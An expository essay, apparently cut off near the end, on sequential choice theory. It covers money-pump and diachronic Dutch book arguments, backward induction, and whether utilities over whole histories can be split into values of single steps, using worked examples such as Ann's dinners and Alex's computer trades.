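# Sequential Choice, Exploitation and the Value of Whole Histories

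## Decision trees, preferences and money pumps

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given beliefs and preferences should choose. In its textbook form, it deals with one choice at a time, and the agent compares what each option might lead to and takes the best. The theory of sequential choice, or dynamic choice, deals with agents that choose more than once, where early choices help determine which choices come later. Economists and philosophers have argued about it since the 1950s, largely because an agent can make a series of choices, each right by its own preferences, and end up with a loss that was certain from the start.

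Theorists disagree about what has gone wrong in such a case. Some blame the agent's preferences. Others blame its habit of judging each choice alone. They hold that the agent should compare complete courses of events, from the first choice to the last payoff, and reason backward from the end to decide what to do now. To do this, the agent needs utilities and probabilities for whole courses of events. That is a demanding requirement, and a small example can introduce most of the tools needed to judge whether it is too demanding.

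### Trees, histories and plans

Suppose someone offers Ann $40. She can take the money and stop there, or give it up for a flip of a fair coin. She gets nothing if the coin lands tails, but if it lands heads she can choose either $100 in cash or a seat at a sold-out concert.

A decision tree lays this out from left to right as a set of branching points, or nodes. Ann's tree has two choice nodes. At the first, she either takes the $40 or enters the draw, and at the second, she chooses between the cash and the concert. Between them is a chance node, where a coin toss determines the branch. A history is one complete path through the tree, including every choice, chance event and payoff on it. Ann's tree has four histories: she takes the $40; she enters and the coin lands tails; she enters, wins and takes the cash; or she enters, wins and takes the concert.

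A plan is a rule for what to do at every choice node the agent might reach. Ann has three: take the $40; enter and pick the cash if she wins; or enter and pick the concert if she wins. There are fewer plans than histories because she doesn't control the coin. Each plan gives her a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over outcomes. For example, "enter and pick the concert" gives her a 50% chance of the concert and a 50% chance of nothing.

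An outcome is whatever the theory assigns utility to, and how much it includes is disputed. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of the kind of argument described below, takes a final outcome to be a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. That may be just a sum of money. But if Ann would regret having turned down $40 if the coin landed tails, then "nothing" and "nothing, after turning down $40" are different outcomes for her. One reader of the *Decision Theory FAQ*, an introduction on the web forum LessWrong, objected to marking payoffs only at the tips of a tree and wanted to spread them over all the actions and events leading there, because "in the general case agents care about the whole history". For now, we can treat outcomes as prizes or sums of money.

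### Expected utility, independence and the sure-thing principle

Utilities are numbers that measure preferences, and we derive them from preferences over lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces the method to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. We can assign a utility of 0 to Ann's worst outcome, nothing, and 10 to her best, the concert. If she has no preference between $40 for certain and a 40% chance of the concert (and otherwise nothing), then $40 has a utility of 4. We will assume that the same test gives $100 a utility of 7. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, but the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are not.

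The expected utility of a lottery L is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(L) = Σ p(o) × u(o)

Here the sum runs over all outcomes o, p(o) is the probability of o under L, and u(o) is the utility of o. According to expected utility theory, a rational agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. Taking the $40 is worth 4 to Ann. Entering for the concert is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and entering for the cash is worth 3.5. So her best plan is to enter and pick the concert. But entering is a good idea only if she would then pick the concert, because entering for the cash is worth less than taking the $40.

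Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries fit this formula, for some utility function, if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that of any two lotteries the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Continuity requires, roughly, that anything of middling value be exactly as good as some gamble between something better and something worse, as $40 is for Ann. The fourth axiom is independence. For any lotteries A, B and C, and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1:

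A is preferred to B if and only if pA + (1−p)C is preferred to pB + (1−p)C.

The expression pA + (1−p)C stands for the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Under independence, if Ann prefers the concert to $100, she must also prefer a coin flip for the concert or nothing to a coin flip for $100 or nothing. The axiom excludes p = 0 because both mixtures would then be C. Gustafsson distinguishes several versions of independence by strength. The weakest rules out only a reversal, in which an agent prefers A to B but prefers the mixture containing B to the mixture containing A.

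Independence applies to lotteries whose probabilities are given. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage did not take probabilities as given. His agents choose among acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every way the world might be. If an agent's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, they determine both its probabilities and its utilities. His counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle, by which the preference between two acts does not depend on what their outcomes are in the states of the world where those outcomes are the same. The full statement of the principle uses four acts and an event E.

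| Act | Outcome if E happens | Outcome if E does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| f | X | Z |
| g | Y | Z |
| f′ | X | W |
| g′ | Y | W |

An agent who finds g at least as good as f must find g′ at least as good as f′, since replacing Z with W changes both acts in the same way. If two day trips end in the same museum whenever it rains, which museum it is should not affect the choice between them.

Many people violate both principles, even though they sound like common sense. The economist Maurice Allais described the best-known pattern in 1953. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, people refuse a 1% risk of getting nothing when the alternative is a sure $2,400, even though the risk comes with a good chance of $2,500. They accept the same risk for the same gain once both options carry a 66% chance of nothing. Defenders of the pattern hold that few of these people feel they have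 made a mistake when someone points this out. Anyone who wants to call them irrational therefore needs an argument that does more than repeat the axiom. The favourite candidate is the money pump, and its simplest version is aimed at transitivity.

### The simple money pump

An agent has cyclic preferences if it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In Gustafsson's example, a coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and when she tastes no difference she prefers less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she has a sweet tooth. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

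The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) illustrates the money pump with a man called Alex, who has such preferences over three types of computer. He owns a computer of type C and has $100 to spend. He would pay $1 to act on each of his preferences, and he receives a series of offers that let him do so.

| Stage | Computer he holds | Paid so far | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
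| Start | C | $0 | $100 |
| After trading C for B | B | $1 | $99 |
| After trading B for A | A | $2 | $98 |
| After trading A for C | C | $3 | $97 |

Alex is back with the type of computer he started with, $3 poorer, and the offers can begin again. The exact fee does not matter, because Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers X to Y still prefers X when it comes with a small enough cost. If a dollar is too much for Alex, the fee can be a cent. This assumption rules out the reply that an agent could keep its cyclic preferences and avoid exploitation by never paying for a trade.

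The first published case of this kind dates from 1955. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, who credited it to Norman Dalkey, imagined an academic with cyclic preferences over three posts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. A dean charges him for each switch. Gustafsson doubts that they meant to show the man paying for something he could have kept; they may only have wanted to show that he would regret whichever post he chose. The name "money pump" came ten years later.

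Alex's misfortune is not enough for a money-pump argument as Gustafsson defines it. A money-pump argument for a requirement of rationality has to show that there is a possible situation in which agents who violate the requirement, but are otherwise rational, pay for something that was already theirs to keep, despite understanding the whole decision problem from the start. The situation only has to be possible, so it doesn't matter that dealers like Alex's are rare. But the agent has to know the whole decision tree before making its first choice, and Alex did not know the offers were coming.

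The difference is large. Tell Alex about all three offers beforehand, and he can work out that at the last one he would swap A for C. Taking the second offer would then really mean ending up with C and $97, and he would rather keep B and $99. So he makes one trade and stops, having paid a dollar for a computer he prefers to his old one. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* applies the term "myopic" to the approach that got him into trouble, in which an agent treats each choice as if it were the only one it will ever face. (There are other trees, Gustafsson's among them, that catch cyclic agents who do look ahead.)

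### Three ways of facing one's later choices

Whether an agent loses money thus depends on both its preferences and how it takes its own future choices into account. Ann's draw can illustrate the three standard approaches if we add that she prefers the concert to the cash at the outset, but knows that she will prefer the cash if she wins and has the banknotes in front of her.

- A naive chooser ignores its later changes of mind: Ann enters the draw for the sake of the concert and, if she wins, takes the cash.
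- A sophisticated chooser predicts its later changes of mind and adapts to them: Ann takes the $40, because entering would in fact get her a lottery worth only 3.5.
- A resolute chooser carries out its original plan regardless: Ann enters and, if she wins, takes the concert even though she would by then rather have the money.

By Ann's initial utilities, naive choice gets her 3.5, sophisticated choice 4 and resolute choice 5. Resolute choice does best, but its defenders must explain why Ann should act at the second node on a preference she no longer has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favors sophisticated choice as the rational approach. In the experiment reported in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, however, very few subjects were sophisticated. Most were naive or resolute, with slightly more of them naive.

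The Stanford entry treats "naive" and "myopic" as two names for one approach, but Gustafsson uses "naive" for a chooser that considers all the plans open to it and starts on the best, and "myopic" for one that considers only the next trade.

### What a money-pump argument has to show

A loss by itself shows little about the loser's rationality. An antiques dealer who knows a vase is fake can take money from a buyer with perfectly rational preferences. This is why, as Gustafsson insists, the exploiter must not rely on anything the agent has no way of knowing.

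A money pump must also leave the agent worse off however the chance events turn out, so that the loss can't be put down to bad luck. If Ann enters the draw and the coin lands tails, she goes home with nothing when she could have had $40, but she did nothing wrong, since the draw was worth more to her than the money. When Gustafsson's pumps against violations of independence contain chance nodes, the agent ends up with a worse version of what it could have had in every possible state of the world.

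Gustafsson also holds the agent's preferences fixed throughout the decision tree, so a change of taste cannot explain the loss. He accepts that a real Alex might notice what was happening and revise his preferences, but he thinks this supports his argument, because if Alex has to give up his cyclic preferences to keep his money, then those preferences were the problem. He responds similarly to the experimental finding that people do not let themselves be pumped repeatedly.

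To isolate the effect of Alex's preferences, suppose the same dealer makes the same three surprise offers to Beth, who also starts with C and $100 but prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C. She pays a dollar for B, pays another for A, and turns down the third trade. She finishes with A and $98, which she prefers to what she began with. Beth knew no more than Alex did and faced the same prices, so the two differ only in how they rank A against C. The comparison is good evidence against cyclic preferences in agents who never look ahead, but no evidence against them in agents who do, because Alex avoids exploitation once informed of the coming offers.

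The argument also doesn't depend on the agent valuing money or on the size of the loss. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues that the real problem with cyclic preferences is that they lead the agent to choose a dominated strategy, one that leaves it strictly worse off than another it could have followed. An agent indifferent to money makes no mistake by losing some, so its fee must be in something it does care about.

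Each of Alex's trades was correct by his own preferences, so Gustafsson takes the argument to target the structure of those preferences rather than any single choice. But someone could accept every step of the story and instead blame Alex for valuing the trades one by one, without considering where they would lead.

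## The backward-induction argument for valuing whole histories

If Alex went wrong by valuing his trades one at a time, we need to say how he should have chosen. There are two ways to extend expected utility theory to an agent that chooses repeatedly. The agent can decide afresh at each choice node, predicting what it will do at later nodes and counting those later choices among the consequences of its present options. Or it can choose the best complete plan at the start and then stick to it. Either way, the agent seems to need utilities for complete histories and probabilities for how a history might continue.

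### The argument, premise by premise

The argument is easier to follow for an agent that decides node by node.

1. An agent that judges each trade on its own can end up with a loss that was certain from the start.
2. To avoid such a loss through foresight, the agent must judge each option by what it will eventually lead to. That depends partly on the agent's own later choices, so it has to predict them.
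3. The predictions have to start at the last choice nodes, because only there does the right choice not depend on a later one.
4. At a last node, the agent compares ends of the tree (or lotteries over them), and each end completes exactly one history.
5. Therefore, the agent needs a utility for every complete history and, if there are chance events, a probability for every way in which an unfinished history can continue.

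Alex's surprise trades are enough to support premise 1. The LessWrong post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the agent in such a story could just look at the full tree, but premise 2 recommends doing that.

Premise 2 holds even when nobody is trying to take the agent's money. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*, describe a walker who can buy a newspaper for its weather forecast before deciding whether to take a waterproof. With the waterproof, the walk is worth 10 in the rain and 15 in dry weather. Without it, the walk is worth 5 in the rain and 20 in dry weather. The newspaper costs 1, and considered alone, the purchase is just a loss of 1. Suppose the chance of rain is 50% and the forecast is always right. Without the newspaper, the walk has an expected utility of 12.5 whether or not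 the walker takes the waterproof. A walker who buys the newspaper and follows the forecast gets 9 in the rain and 19 in dry weather, for an expected utility of 14. One who buys it and takes the waterproof regardless gets only 11.5. We can't tell whether the newspaper is worth buying until we know what the walker will do with it.

Premise 3 is true of any finite tree. Premise 4 is also true, but it does not imply that the path has to matter. Only one path leads to each end of a tree, so utilities for ends are also utilities for histories. Alex could care only about the computer and the money he has at the end. He would still have utilities for histories, but they would be equal whenever two histories left him with the same computer and the same amount of money.

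The argument is weak at the step to 5. At a last node, Alex only has to know which of two ends he prefers, and he can know that from his pairwise preferences even though they are cyclic. That was enough for the sophisticated Alex to work backward from the third trade and stop after the first. So someone could accept premises 1 to 4 and deny that foresight requires a utility function. To see whether they'd be right, we first need to know what an agent with such a function would do.

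### The recursion and the two dinners

Let h be the history so far, which may be unfinished. The value of h, written V(h), is the expected utility the agent can look forward to from that point if it chooses well. When h is complete, V(h) is simply u(h), its utility. Otherwise:

V(h) = max over actions a of Σ P(e | h, a) × V(h, a, e)

Here e ranges over the events that could come next, P(e | h, a) is the probability of e given the history h and the action a, and (h, a, e) is h extended by that action and event. Since each value depends only on the values of longer histories, the agent can start from complete histories and work backward. The formula expresses this backward induction as a recursion, meaning that V appears on both sides.

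Suppose Ann will eat at the same restaurant on two evenings, and each time she can order fish (F) or meat (M). There is a 0.25 chance that the kitchen will have only fish on the second evening, whatever she orders on the first. She likes variety, and she would rather have the meat second:

u(FM) = 10, u(MF) = 8, u(FF) = 6, u(MM) = 5

Working backward, she starts with the second evening.

| First dinner | Second menu | Best second dinner | Value |
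|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | Fish and meat | Meat | 10 |
| Fish | Fish only | Fish | 6 |
| Meat | Fish and meat | Fish | 8 |
| Meat | Fish only | Fish | 8 |

Ordering fish on the first evening is therefore worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9, and ordering meat is worth 8. So she orders fish first, then meat on the second evening if the kitchen has it.

To decide by plans instead, she makes one comparison at the start.

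| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Fish, then meat if available | 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9 |
| Meat, then fish | 8 |
| Fish, then fish | 6 |
| Meat, then meat if available | 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 8 = 5.75 |

The best plan is the one she arrived at by working backward, and its value is again 9.

Ann couldn't have used one utility for fish and another for meat, because she prefers meat after fish and fish after meat, although some agents' preferences do allow them to add up separate utilities for each step. Her dependence on the past is compatible with separability, the principle that what is rational at a node depends only on what the agent can still reach from it. Gustafsson relies on this principle for backward induction. After fish, Ann can reach only FM and FF, and after meat, only MF and MM. Her first dinner matters on the second evening because it is part of every history still open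 to her.

### Why the two methods agree

The agreement in Ann's case holds in general. We can prove that V(h) is always the highest expected utility that any plan can achieve from h onward.

If h is complete, there is nothing left to plan, and V(h) = u(h). If h is unfinished, we can assume that the claim holds for every longer history that continues it. A plan from h onward consists of a next action a and, for each event e that might follow, a continuation of the plan. Its expected utility is the sum, over these events, of P(e | h, a) times the expected utility of the continuation for e. The agent can choose each continuation separately, and no probability is negative, so it gets the largest sum by choosing the best continuation for every event. By assumption, the best continuation after e has expected utility V(h, a, e). The best plan that starts with a therefore has expected utility Σ P(e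 | h, a) × V(h, a, e). The best plan overall starts with whichever action makes this sum largest, and that largest sum is V(h) by definition. So the claim holds for h too, and repeating this step extends it back to the start of the tree.

This also means that an agent who picks a maximising action at every node thereby follows a plan with the highest expected utility. Conversely, a best plan prescribes a maximising action at every node that it gives the agent some chance of reaching. (A plan can include a terrible choice at a node of probability zero without any loss in expected utility, which is why Huntley and Troffaes state the agreement for chance events with non-zero probabilities.)

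The proof depends on four conditions:

- The utility function u stays the same throughout. If Ann's tastes changed between the two dinners, the continuation she chose on the second evening might not be the one that was best by her original utilities.
- The agent updates its beliefs by conditioning on what has happened. On reaching h, it must use the same P(e | h, a) that it used to compare plans at the start.
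- The agent has perfect recall. If it couldn't tell two histories apart, it couldn't choose a separate continuation for each.
- Chance does not respond to the plan. The probability of an event may depend on what the agent has already done, but not on what it would do elsewhere in the tree. The proof would fail if the kitchen took meat off the menu because the cook had foreseen that Ann would order it.

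Huntley and Troffaes use a stricter version of the last condition, in which the agent's decisions do not affect how likely events are. In some puzzle cases where recall or independence from the plan fails, the two methods give different recommendations.

The argument also relies on expected utility itself. We could maximise each continuation separately only because the formula adds up the branches, so that what happens on one branch has no effect on how good another is, which is what independence requires. Huntley and Troffaes consider choice rules in general, including rules that use neither probabilities nor utilities, and ask when the best plans for a whole tree prescribe the same choices in a part of the tree as the agent would make if that part were the whole tree. They prove that this happens if and only if the rule satisfies three conditions: a complete, transitive ranking of the options,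 a form of independence, and a technical condition about events that have already occurred. An opponent of independence can therefore reject the equivalence.

### One set of probabilities for the whole tree

The recursion requires probabilities at every node, and we've assumed that the later ones come from the earlier ones by conditioning. The diachronic Dutch book argument, which is closely related to the money pump, supports that assumption. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable by its own probabilities but that together guarantee it a loss. In a diachronic Dutch book, the agent makes the bets at different times.

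Carl thinks there is a 1/5 chance that his barometer will fall tonight, and that if it does, the probability of rain tomorrow is 3/4. But he has an odd rule for changing his mind, which is to put the probability of rain at 1/2 if the barometer falls. (The numbers come from Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight*.) We assume that Carl's utilities match his winnings in dollars. A bookmaker who knows his rule offers him three bets.

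- Tonight, Carl pays $1 for a bet that returns $5 if the barometer falls.
- Also tonight, he pays $15 for a bet that returns $20 if it rains. If the barometer doesn't fall, he gets his $15 back.
- If the barometer falls, the bookmaker pays Carl $10, and Carl pays him $20 if it rains.

Carl regards each bet as fair when he makes it. A 1/5 chance of $5 is worth $1, and a 3/4 chance of $20 is worth $15. Once the barometer has fallen, he thinks there is only a 1/2 chance that he will have to pay the $20, so $10 is the right price.

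| What happens | Bet on the barometer | First bet on rain | Second bet on rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barometer doesn't fall | −$1 | $0 | not made | −$1 |
| It falls, and it rains | +$4 | +$5 | −$10 | −$1 |
| It falls, and it stays dry | +$4 | −$15 | +$10 | −$1 |

In effect, Carl buys a bet on rain for $15 and sells it back for $10. The bet on the barometer then spreads his loss evenly over all three cases. In general, let p be the agent's present probability for rain given the evidence, q the probability it plans to have after getting that evidence, and S the amount at stake on rain. If p is greater than q, the bookmaker can guarantee himself

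S × (p − q) × P(evidence)

by also selling the agent a bet on the evidence that pays S × (p − q). For Carl, this is 20 × 1/4 × 1/5 = 1. If q is greater than p, the bookmaker has the agent sell the bet on rain first and buy it back later. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, gives an example of this kind, where the agent sells a bet for 50 cents, buys it back for 60 cents, and loses 2 cents whatever happens.

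The bookmaker's profit disappears only if q equals p. This applies to every piece of evidence to which the agent gives a positive probability, so at every corresponding node of the tree, the agent's planned belief must be its original belief conditional on the history so far. For any plan the agent might follow, a single initial probability distribution over complete histories, called a prior, therefore determines all of its later beliefs.

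The argument applies only to planned changes of belief. Paul Teller published the first proof in 1973 and credited it to David Lewis. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) states Lewis's conclusion as a norm for how an agent should plan to update. According to *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, someone who arrives at new probabilities after learning something, without following a rule set in advance, is not open to a Dutch book. The bookmaker needs to know the rule to know which way to bet.

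Rabinowicz considers a persistent bookmaker, who will propose the last bet whenever the barometer falls, regardless of what happened earlier. Carl foresees this and knows that he will accept. By his present probabilities, that bet will cost him $5 on average if the barometer falls ($10 minus 3/4 of $20), which makes an expected loss of $1 as of tonight. Refusing tonight's two bets doesn't reduce this expected loss, since he considers them fair. If the bookmaker adds a few cents in Carl's favor to each bet, Carl expects to do better by taking all three, even though he knows that together they guarantee a loss. His plan to update badly causes the expected loss, and the two early bets make it certain.

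### Can foresight stop the pump?

The same kind of persistence matters for cyclic preferences. In 1986, Frederic Schick answered the original money-pump argument by arguing that an agent who sees "what is in store for him" can turn down the trades. Rabinowicz shows that this holds for the standard pump, however many goods are in the cycle and however many rounds the exploiter has planned. An agent that uses backward induction predicts correctly where the first trade will lead, so it accepts only if it prefers that final result to what it already has.

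But as Dougherty points out in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, this defence works only if the agent can keep what it has by refusing the first trade. Rabinowicz's own pump takes away that option. Suppose the dealer tells Alex that he will visit exactly three times. As before, Alex starts with computer C and $100, and each trade costs $1 and takes him from C to B, from B to A, or from A back to C. If he refuses an offer, the dealer will repeat it on his next visit. What Alex ends up with then depends only on how many trades he makes:

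- none: C and $100
- one: B and $99
- two: A and $98
- three: C and $97

He prefers each of these results to the one before it, although he also prefers C with $100 to C with $97.

On the third visit, Alex will accept whatever trade he is offered, because it gets him something he prefers and he has no later visits to consider. Knowing this, he can work out what to do on the second visit, and then on the first.

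| Visit | Computer he holds | Final result if he accepts | Final result if he refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | B | C and $97 | A and $98 |
| Second | C | A and $98 | B and $99 |
| First | C | C and $97 | A and $98 |

Alex prefers to accept in every row, so he makes all three trades and pays $3 for the computer he started with, knowing from the beginning that this would happen. He would accept every trade however many visits there were. If he is going to accept on every later visit, refusing now means making exactly one fewer trade, and he always prefers to make the extra trade.

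Critics of backward induction reply that Alex, in predicting what he would do on the second visit with C in hand, assumes that he would still choose rationally and still trust himself to do so later. But if backward induction is right, he could only be in that position after an irrational refusal on the first visit, so it is unclear why he should trust himself then. Dougherty accuses Rabinowicz of overlooking this problem, but the remark he quotes comes from Rabinowicz's discussion of the standard pump, where it is correct. The problem does arise for the pump with a persistent dealer. To adapt a case from Gustafsson, suppose Alex predicts that if he accepts the first offer, he will foolishly refuse the next two and end up with B and $99, whereas if he refuses the first offer, he will choose well afterward and end up with A and $98. He should then refuse. That makes accepting the first offer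 irrational, so the foolish choices he predicts would only follow an irrational one. We can't rule out his predictions unless we insist that agents stay rational after acting irrationally.

Rabinowicz (2001) had already tried to get around this problem in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, which describes a tree where backward induction leads an agent with cyclic preferences to defeat its own purposes, without the disputed assumption. But the agent only forgoes a gain, and nobody takes its money. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, turn that tree into a real pump, which they call the Upfront Money Pump. In Alex's version, he again holds C and has $100, and the dealer announces three offers in advance. The dealing ends as soon as Alex accepts one.

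- Pay $1 to keep C.
- If he refuses, swap C for A, free of charge.
- If he refuses again, swap C for B, free of charge.

If Alex got to the last offer, he would take B, which he prefers to C. So at the second offer he would in effect be choosing between A and B, and he would take A. That means his first choice is between C with $99 and A with $100. Since he prefers C to A by more than a dollar, he pays. He could have kept both his computer and his dollar by refusing all three offers.

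Every choice that backward induction prescribes here ends the series of offers, so we can defend backward induction in this case without saying how Alex would behave after an irrational choice. We need only assume that he remains rational, and trusts himself to remain so, as long as he has made no irrational choices. If it were rational to refuse the first offer, he would still trust himself when he faced the second. If it were rational to refuse that one as well, he would expect to take B at the third offer. But he prefers A to B, so refusing the second offer can't be rational, and he would accept A there. Since he prefers paying $1 for C to getting A, refusing the first offer can't be rational either. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also describe a longer version of the tree in which the agent pays over a million dollars, provided that one cent of extra cost never reverses any of its preferences.

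Someone might object that Alex makes no mistake in paying. He can't secure C and his full $100, because if he refuses the first offer he will accept the second. Gustafsson agrees but, as with the simple pump, he blames the preferences, whose cyclic structure prevents Alex from securing C for free.

Some money pumps don't use backward induction. Dougherty imagines Jones, who has a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream and cyclic preferences over the flavours. A vendor offers to swap vanilla and a little money for strawberry, then strawberry for chocolate, and then chocolate for vanilla. By her own preferences, she is better off accepting each swap, whatever she does about the other two. So she doesn't have to predict anything, and she ends up with the same three pints and less money. But Dougherty acknowledges that his argument applies only to goods that come in units, and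 only if Jones's preference between two pints doesn't depend on how much ice cream she already has. Her choices also must not influence one another. If accepting the first swap would cause her to accept the rest, and refusing it would cause her to refuse them, she should refuse. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz doubt that stable preferences are enough to rule out such influences, because a choice can also affect how rational the agent is later.

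John Cantwell has proposed a tree in which an agent with cyclic preferences, whichever branch it takes, pays for something it could have had for free. But Gustafsson and Rabinowicz note that the agent may not have started with that thing, and could even end up better off than it began. The Upfront Money Pump therefore remains the strongest case.

We can now return to the step to 5. Alex's backward induction was flawless in the Upfront Money Pump, and he still lost a dollar. So foresight combined with pairwise preferences is not enough. What he lacks is a single utility function over the ends of the tree, and he cannot have one, because it would have to satisfy

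u(C, $99) > u(A, $100) > u(B, $100) > u(C, $100) > u(C, $99)

and no number is greater than itself. Deciding by plans doesn't help him either. His plans lead to these four ends, and for each of them there is another that he prefers.

Still, the pump supports only part of what the recursion requires. It is an argument against cycles, and for a finite number of ends, we can represent any preferences without cycles by numbers, giving a higher number to whatever the agent prefers. But the recursion also multiplies utilities by probabilities and adds the results. The Upfront Money Pump has no chance node, so we would need independence or the sure-thing principle to justify that part.

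### Other ways to avoid a sure loss

An agent that has a utility function over histories and meets the four conditions is safe from exploitation. Suppose that, however the chance events turned out, its plan led to a history it assigns lower utility than the one another available plan would have produced. The other plan would then have a higher expected utility, which is impossible because the recursion selects a plan with the highest expected utility.

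This proves that such a utility function is sufficient to avoid a sure loss, but not that it is necessary. An agent that refuses every trade will never pay for what it already has, however cyclic its preferences, though it will also miss out on every good trade. Resolute choice is a less drastic way to avoid the loss. Rabinowicz calls a cycle "benign" if some of the options in it are still worth choosing when all of them are available, and "vicious" if none are. If Alex's cycle is benign, he can choose an acceptable end, such as A, and resolve to take the steps that lead there. He needs this resolve to avoid exploitation. Gustafsson considers a rule that lets an agent with cyclic preferences choose any of the three goods but never one it has needlessly paid for. A naive chooser that uses this rule can still be exploited by the standard pump. It sets out to get A, but once it has A, it can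 no longer keep the original C for free, so the rule allows the last trade.

Rabinowicz also denies that a sure loss would show cyclic preferences to be irrational. Whether an attitude benefits the agent is a separate question from whether the agent has good grounds for it. Someone who expects to be brainwashed has good reason not to defer to the beliefs he will have afterward, even though this exposes him to a Dutch book like Carl's. Cyclic preferences may have good grounds too. Rabinowicz borrows an example from George Schumm about three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each containing a red, a blue and a green ball. The only difference you can see between the first box and the second is that the second has a nicer blue. Between the second and the third, the only visible difference is that the third has a nicer green, and between the third and the first, that the first has a nicer red. It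 seems reasonable to prefer the second to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third.

Rabinowicz recognises that the two cases differ, since the victim of brainwashing expects his judgment to get worse, whereas Alex expects his preferences to stay exactly as they are. Rabinowicz responds by comparing an agent at different times to a married couple with shared property, an analogy he takes from David Christensen. Suppose a wife prefers Y to X and X to Z, and her husband prefers Z to Y. If they own X, a dealer can charge her for trading X for Y, charge him for trading Y for Z, and charge her again for trading Z for X. The couple is certain to lose money, but neither spouse has cyclic preferences or acts irrationally. Similarly, Rabinowicz argues, it is desirable for a person to be well coordinated over time, but rationality doesn't require it.

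The analogy suits Carl better than Alex. The couple lose money because they disagree, and they would be safe if either of them made all the decisions. Carl tonight and Carl tomorrow likewise disagree about the significance of the barometer. But Alex has the same preferences at every node of the Upfront Money Pump, so a disagreement between his earlier and later selves can't explain his loss.

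## When the value of a history breaks up into values of single steps

An agent that uses the recursion needs a utility for every complete history, and there can be many. If Ann ate out on ten evenings and chose between fish and meat each time, she would have 1,024 histories to value. It would be easier to score each dinner separately and add the scores, which would require only 20 of them. This works only if her preferences have a particular structure, which the argument for backward induction does not guarantee.

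### The additivity test

A utility function over histories is additive if each step has a value of its own and the utility of the history is the sum of those values:

u(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = r₁(x₁) + r₂(x₂) + … + rₙ(xₙ)

Here rᵢ(xᵢ) is the value of taking step xᵢ at stage i. The same step can be worth more at one stage than at another, but its value can't depend on what happens at the other stages.

For two dinners, additivity implies that

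u(FM) + u(MF) = u(FF) + u(MM)

because each side contains the value of both dishes on the first evening and of both dishes on the second. Ann's utilities for these four histories were 10, 8, 6 and 5, so the left side is 18 and the right side is 11. Changing the zero or the unit of her utilities would not help, since it would change both sums in the same way and leave them unequal. So no scores for single dinners add up to what Ann wants, even if a dish can score differently on the two evenings.

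### Recording the first dish

Ann can still assign a value to each step if she keeps a record of what she has eaten. An agent's state is whatever it keeps track of when it chooses. If Ann's state on the second evening includes the first dish, the value of the second dinner can depend on that dish.

We can find such values by assigning any utility we like to each unfinished history and valuing each step by the change in utility it makes. Suppose the utility starts at 0 and is 5 after the first dinner, whichever dish she orders.

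| History | Value of first dinner | Value of second dinner, given the first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish, then meat | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Meat, then fish | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Fish, then fish | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Meat, then meat | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Any utility function over histories can be split into values of single steps. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) defines the value of a step t after a history h as u(h·t) − u(h), where h·t is h followed by t. When we add up these differences, the intermediate utilities cancel and only the utility of the complete history remains. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same cancellation to turn any score for a whole sequence into scores for its steps, provided the state identifies everything that came before.

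That proviso is demanding, because Ann could have any of 512 histories behind her before her tenth dinner, and the number doubles with each further evening. Keeping a complete record therefore doesn't simplify her utilities but only rewrites them as sums.

An agent can keep a shorter record of the past by forgetting whatever makes no difference. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, works out how much an agent can forget. He merges two histories if they leave the agent in the same physical state, if each plan for the remaining time is as good after one as after the other, and if both conditions still hold when the same further steps are added to each history. Under his axioms, no coarser record would let the agent value plans recursively. His agents choose amounts to consume, but the idea also applies to Ann. If she cared only about how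 many of her ten dinners were fish, she could merge all histories with the same count, and before the tenth dinner she would have ten possible records instead of 512.

Ann sometimes needs to remember even less if she only wants to choose well. Suppose she gets one unit of utility each time she switches dishes. Haskell's test separates histories with different numbers of switches, because their totals differ. To decide what to order tonight, though, she only has to remember what she ate last night. But she may also need to remember things she doesn't care about. If the restaurant refused to serve anyone fish three nights in a row, her record would have to show whether she was about to reach the limit.

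### Utility at each stage or only at the end

Running totals raise another problem when the agent's choices affect the number of steps. In the 2024 blog post *Aggregating utility across time*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes two ways to model a series of choices. In the first, the agent gets some utility at each stage, and these utilities add up. A chess player, for example, might enjoy a surprising move as well as the eventual win. In the second, which is standard in philosophy and economic theory, the whole series produces one outcome, such as winning, whose utility doesn't depend on the path that led to it.

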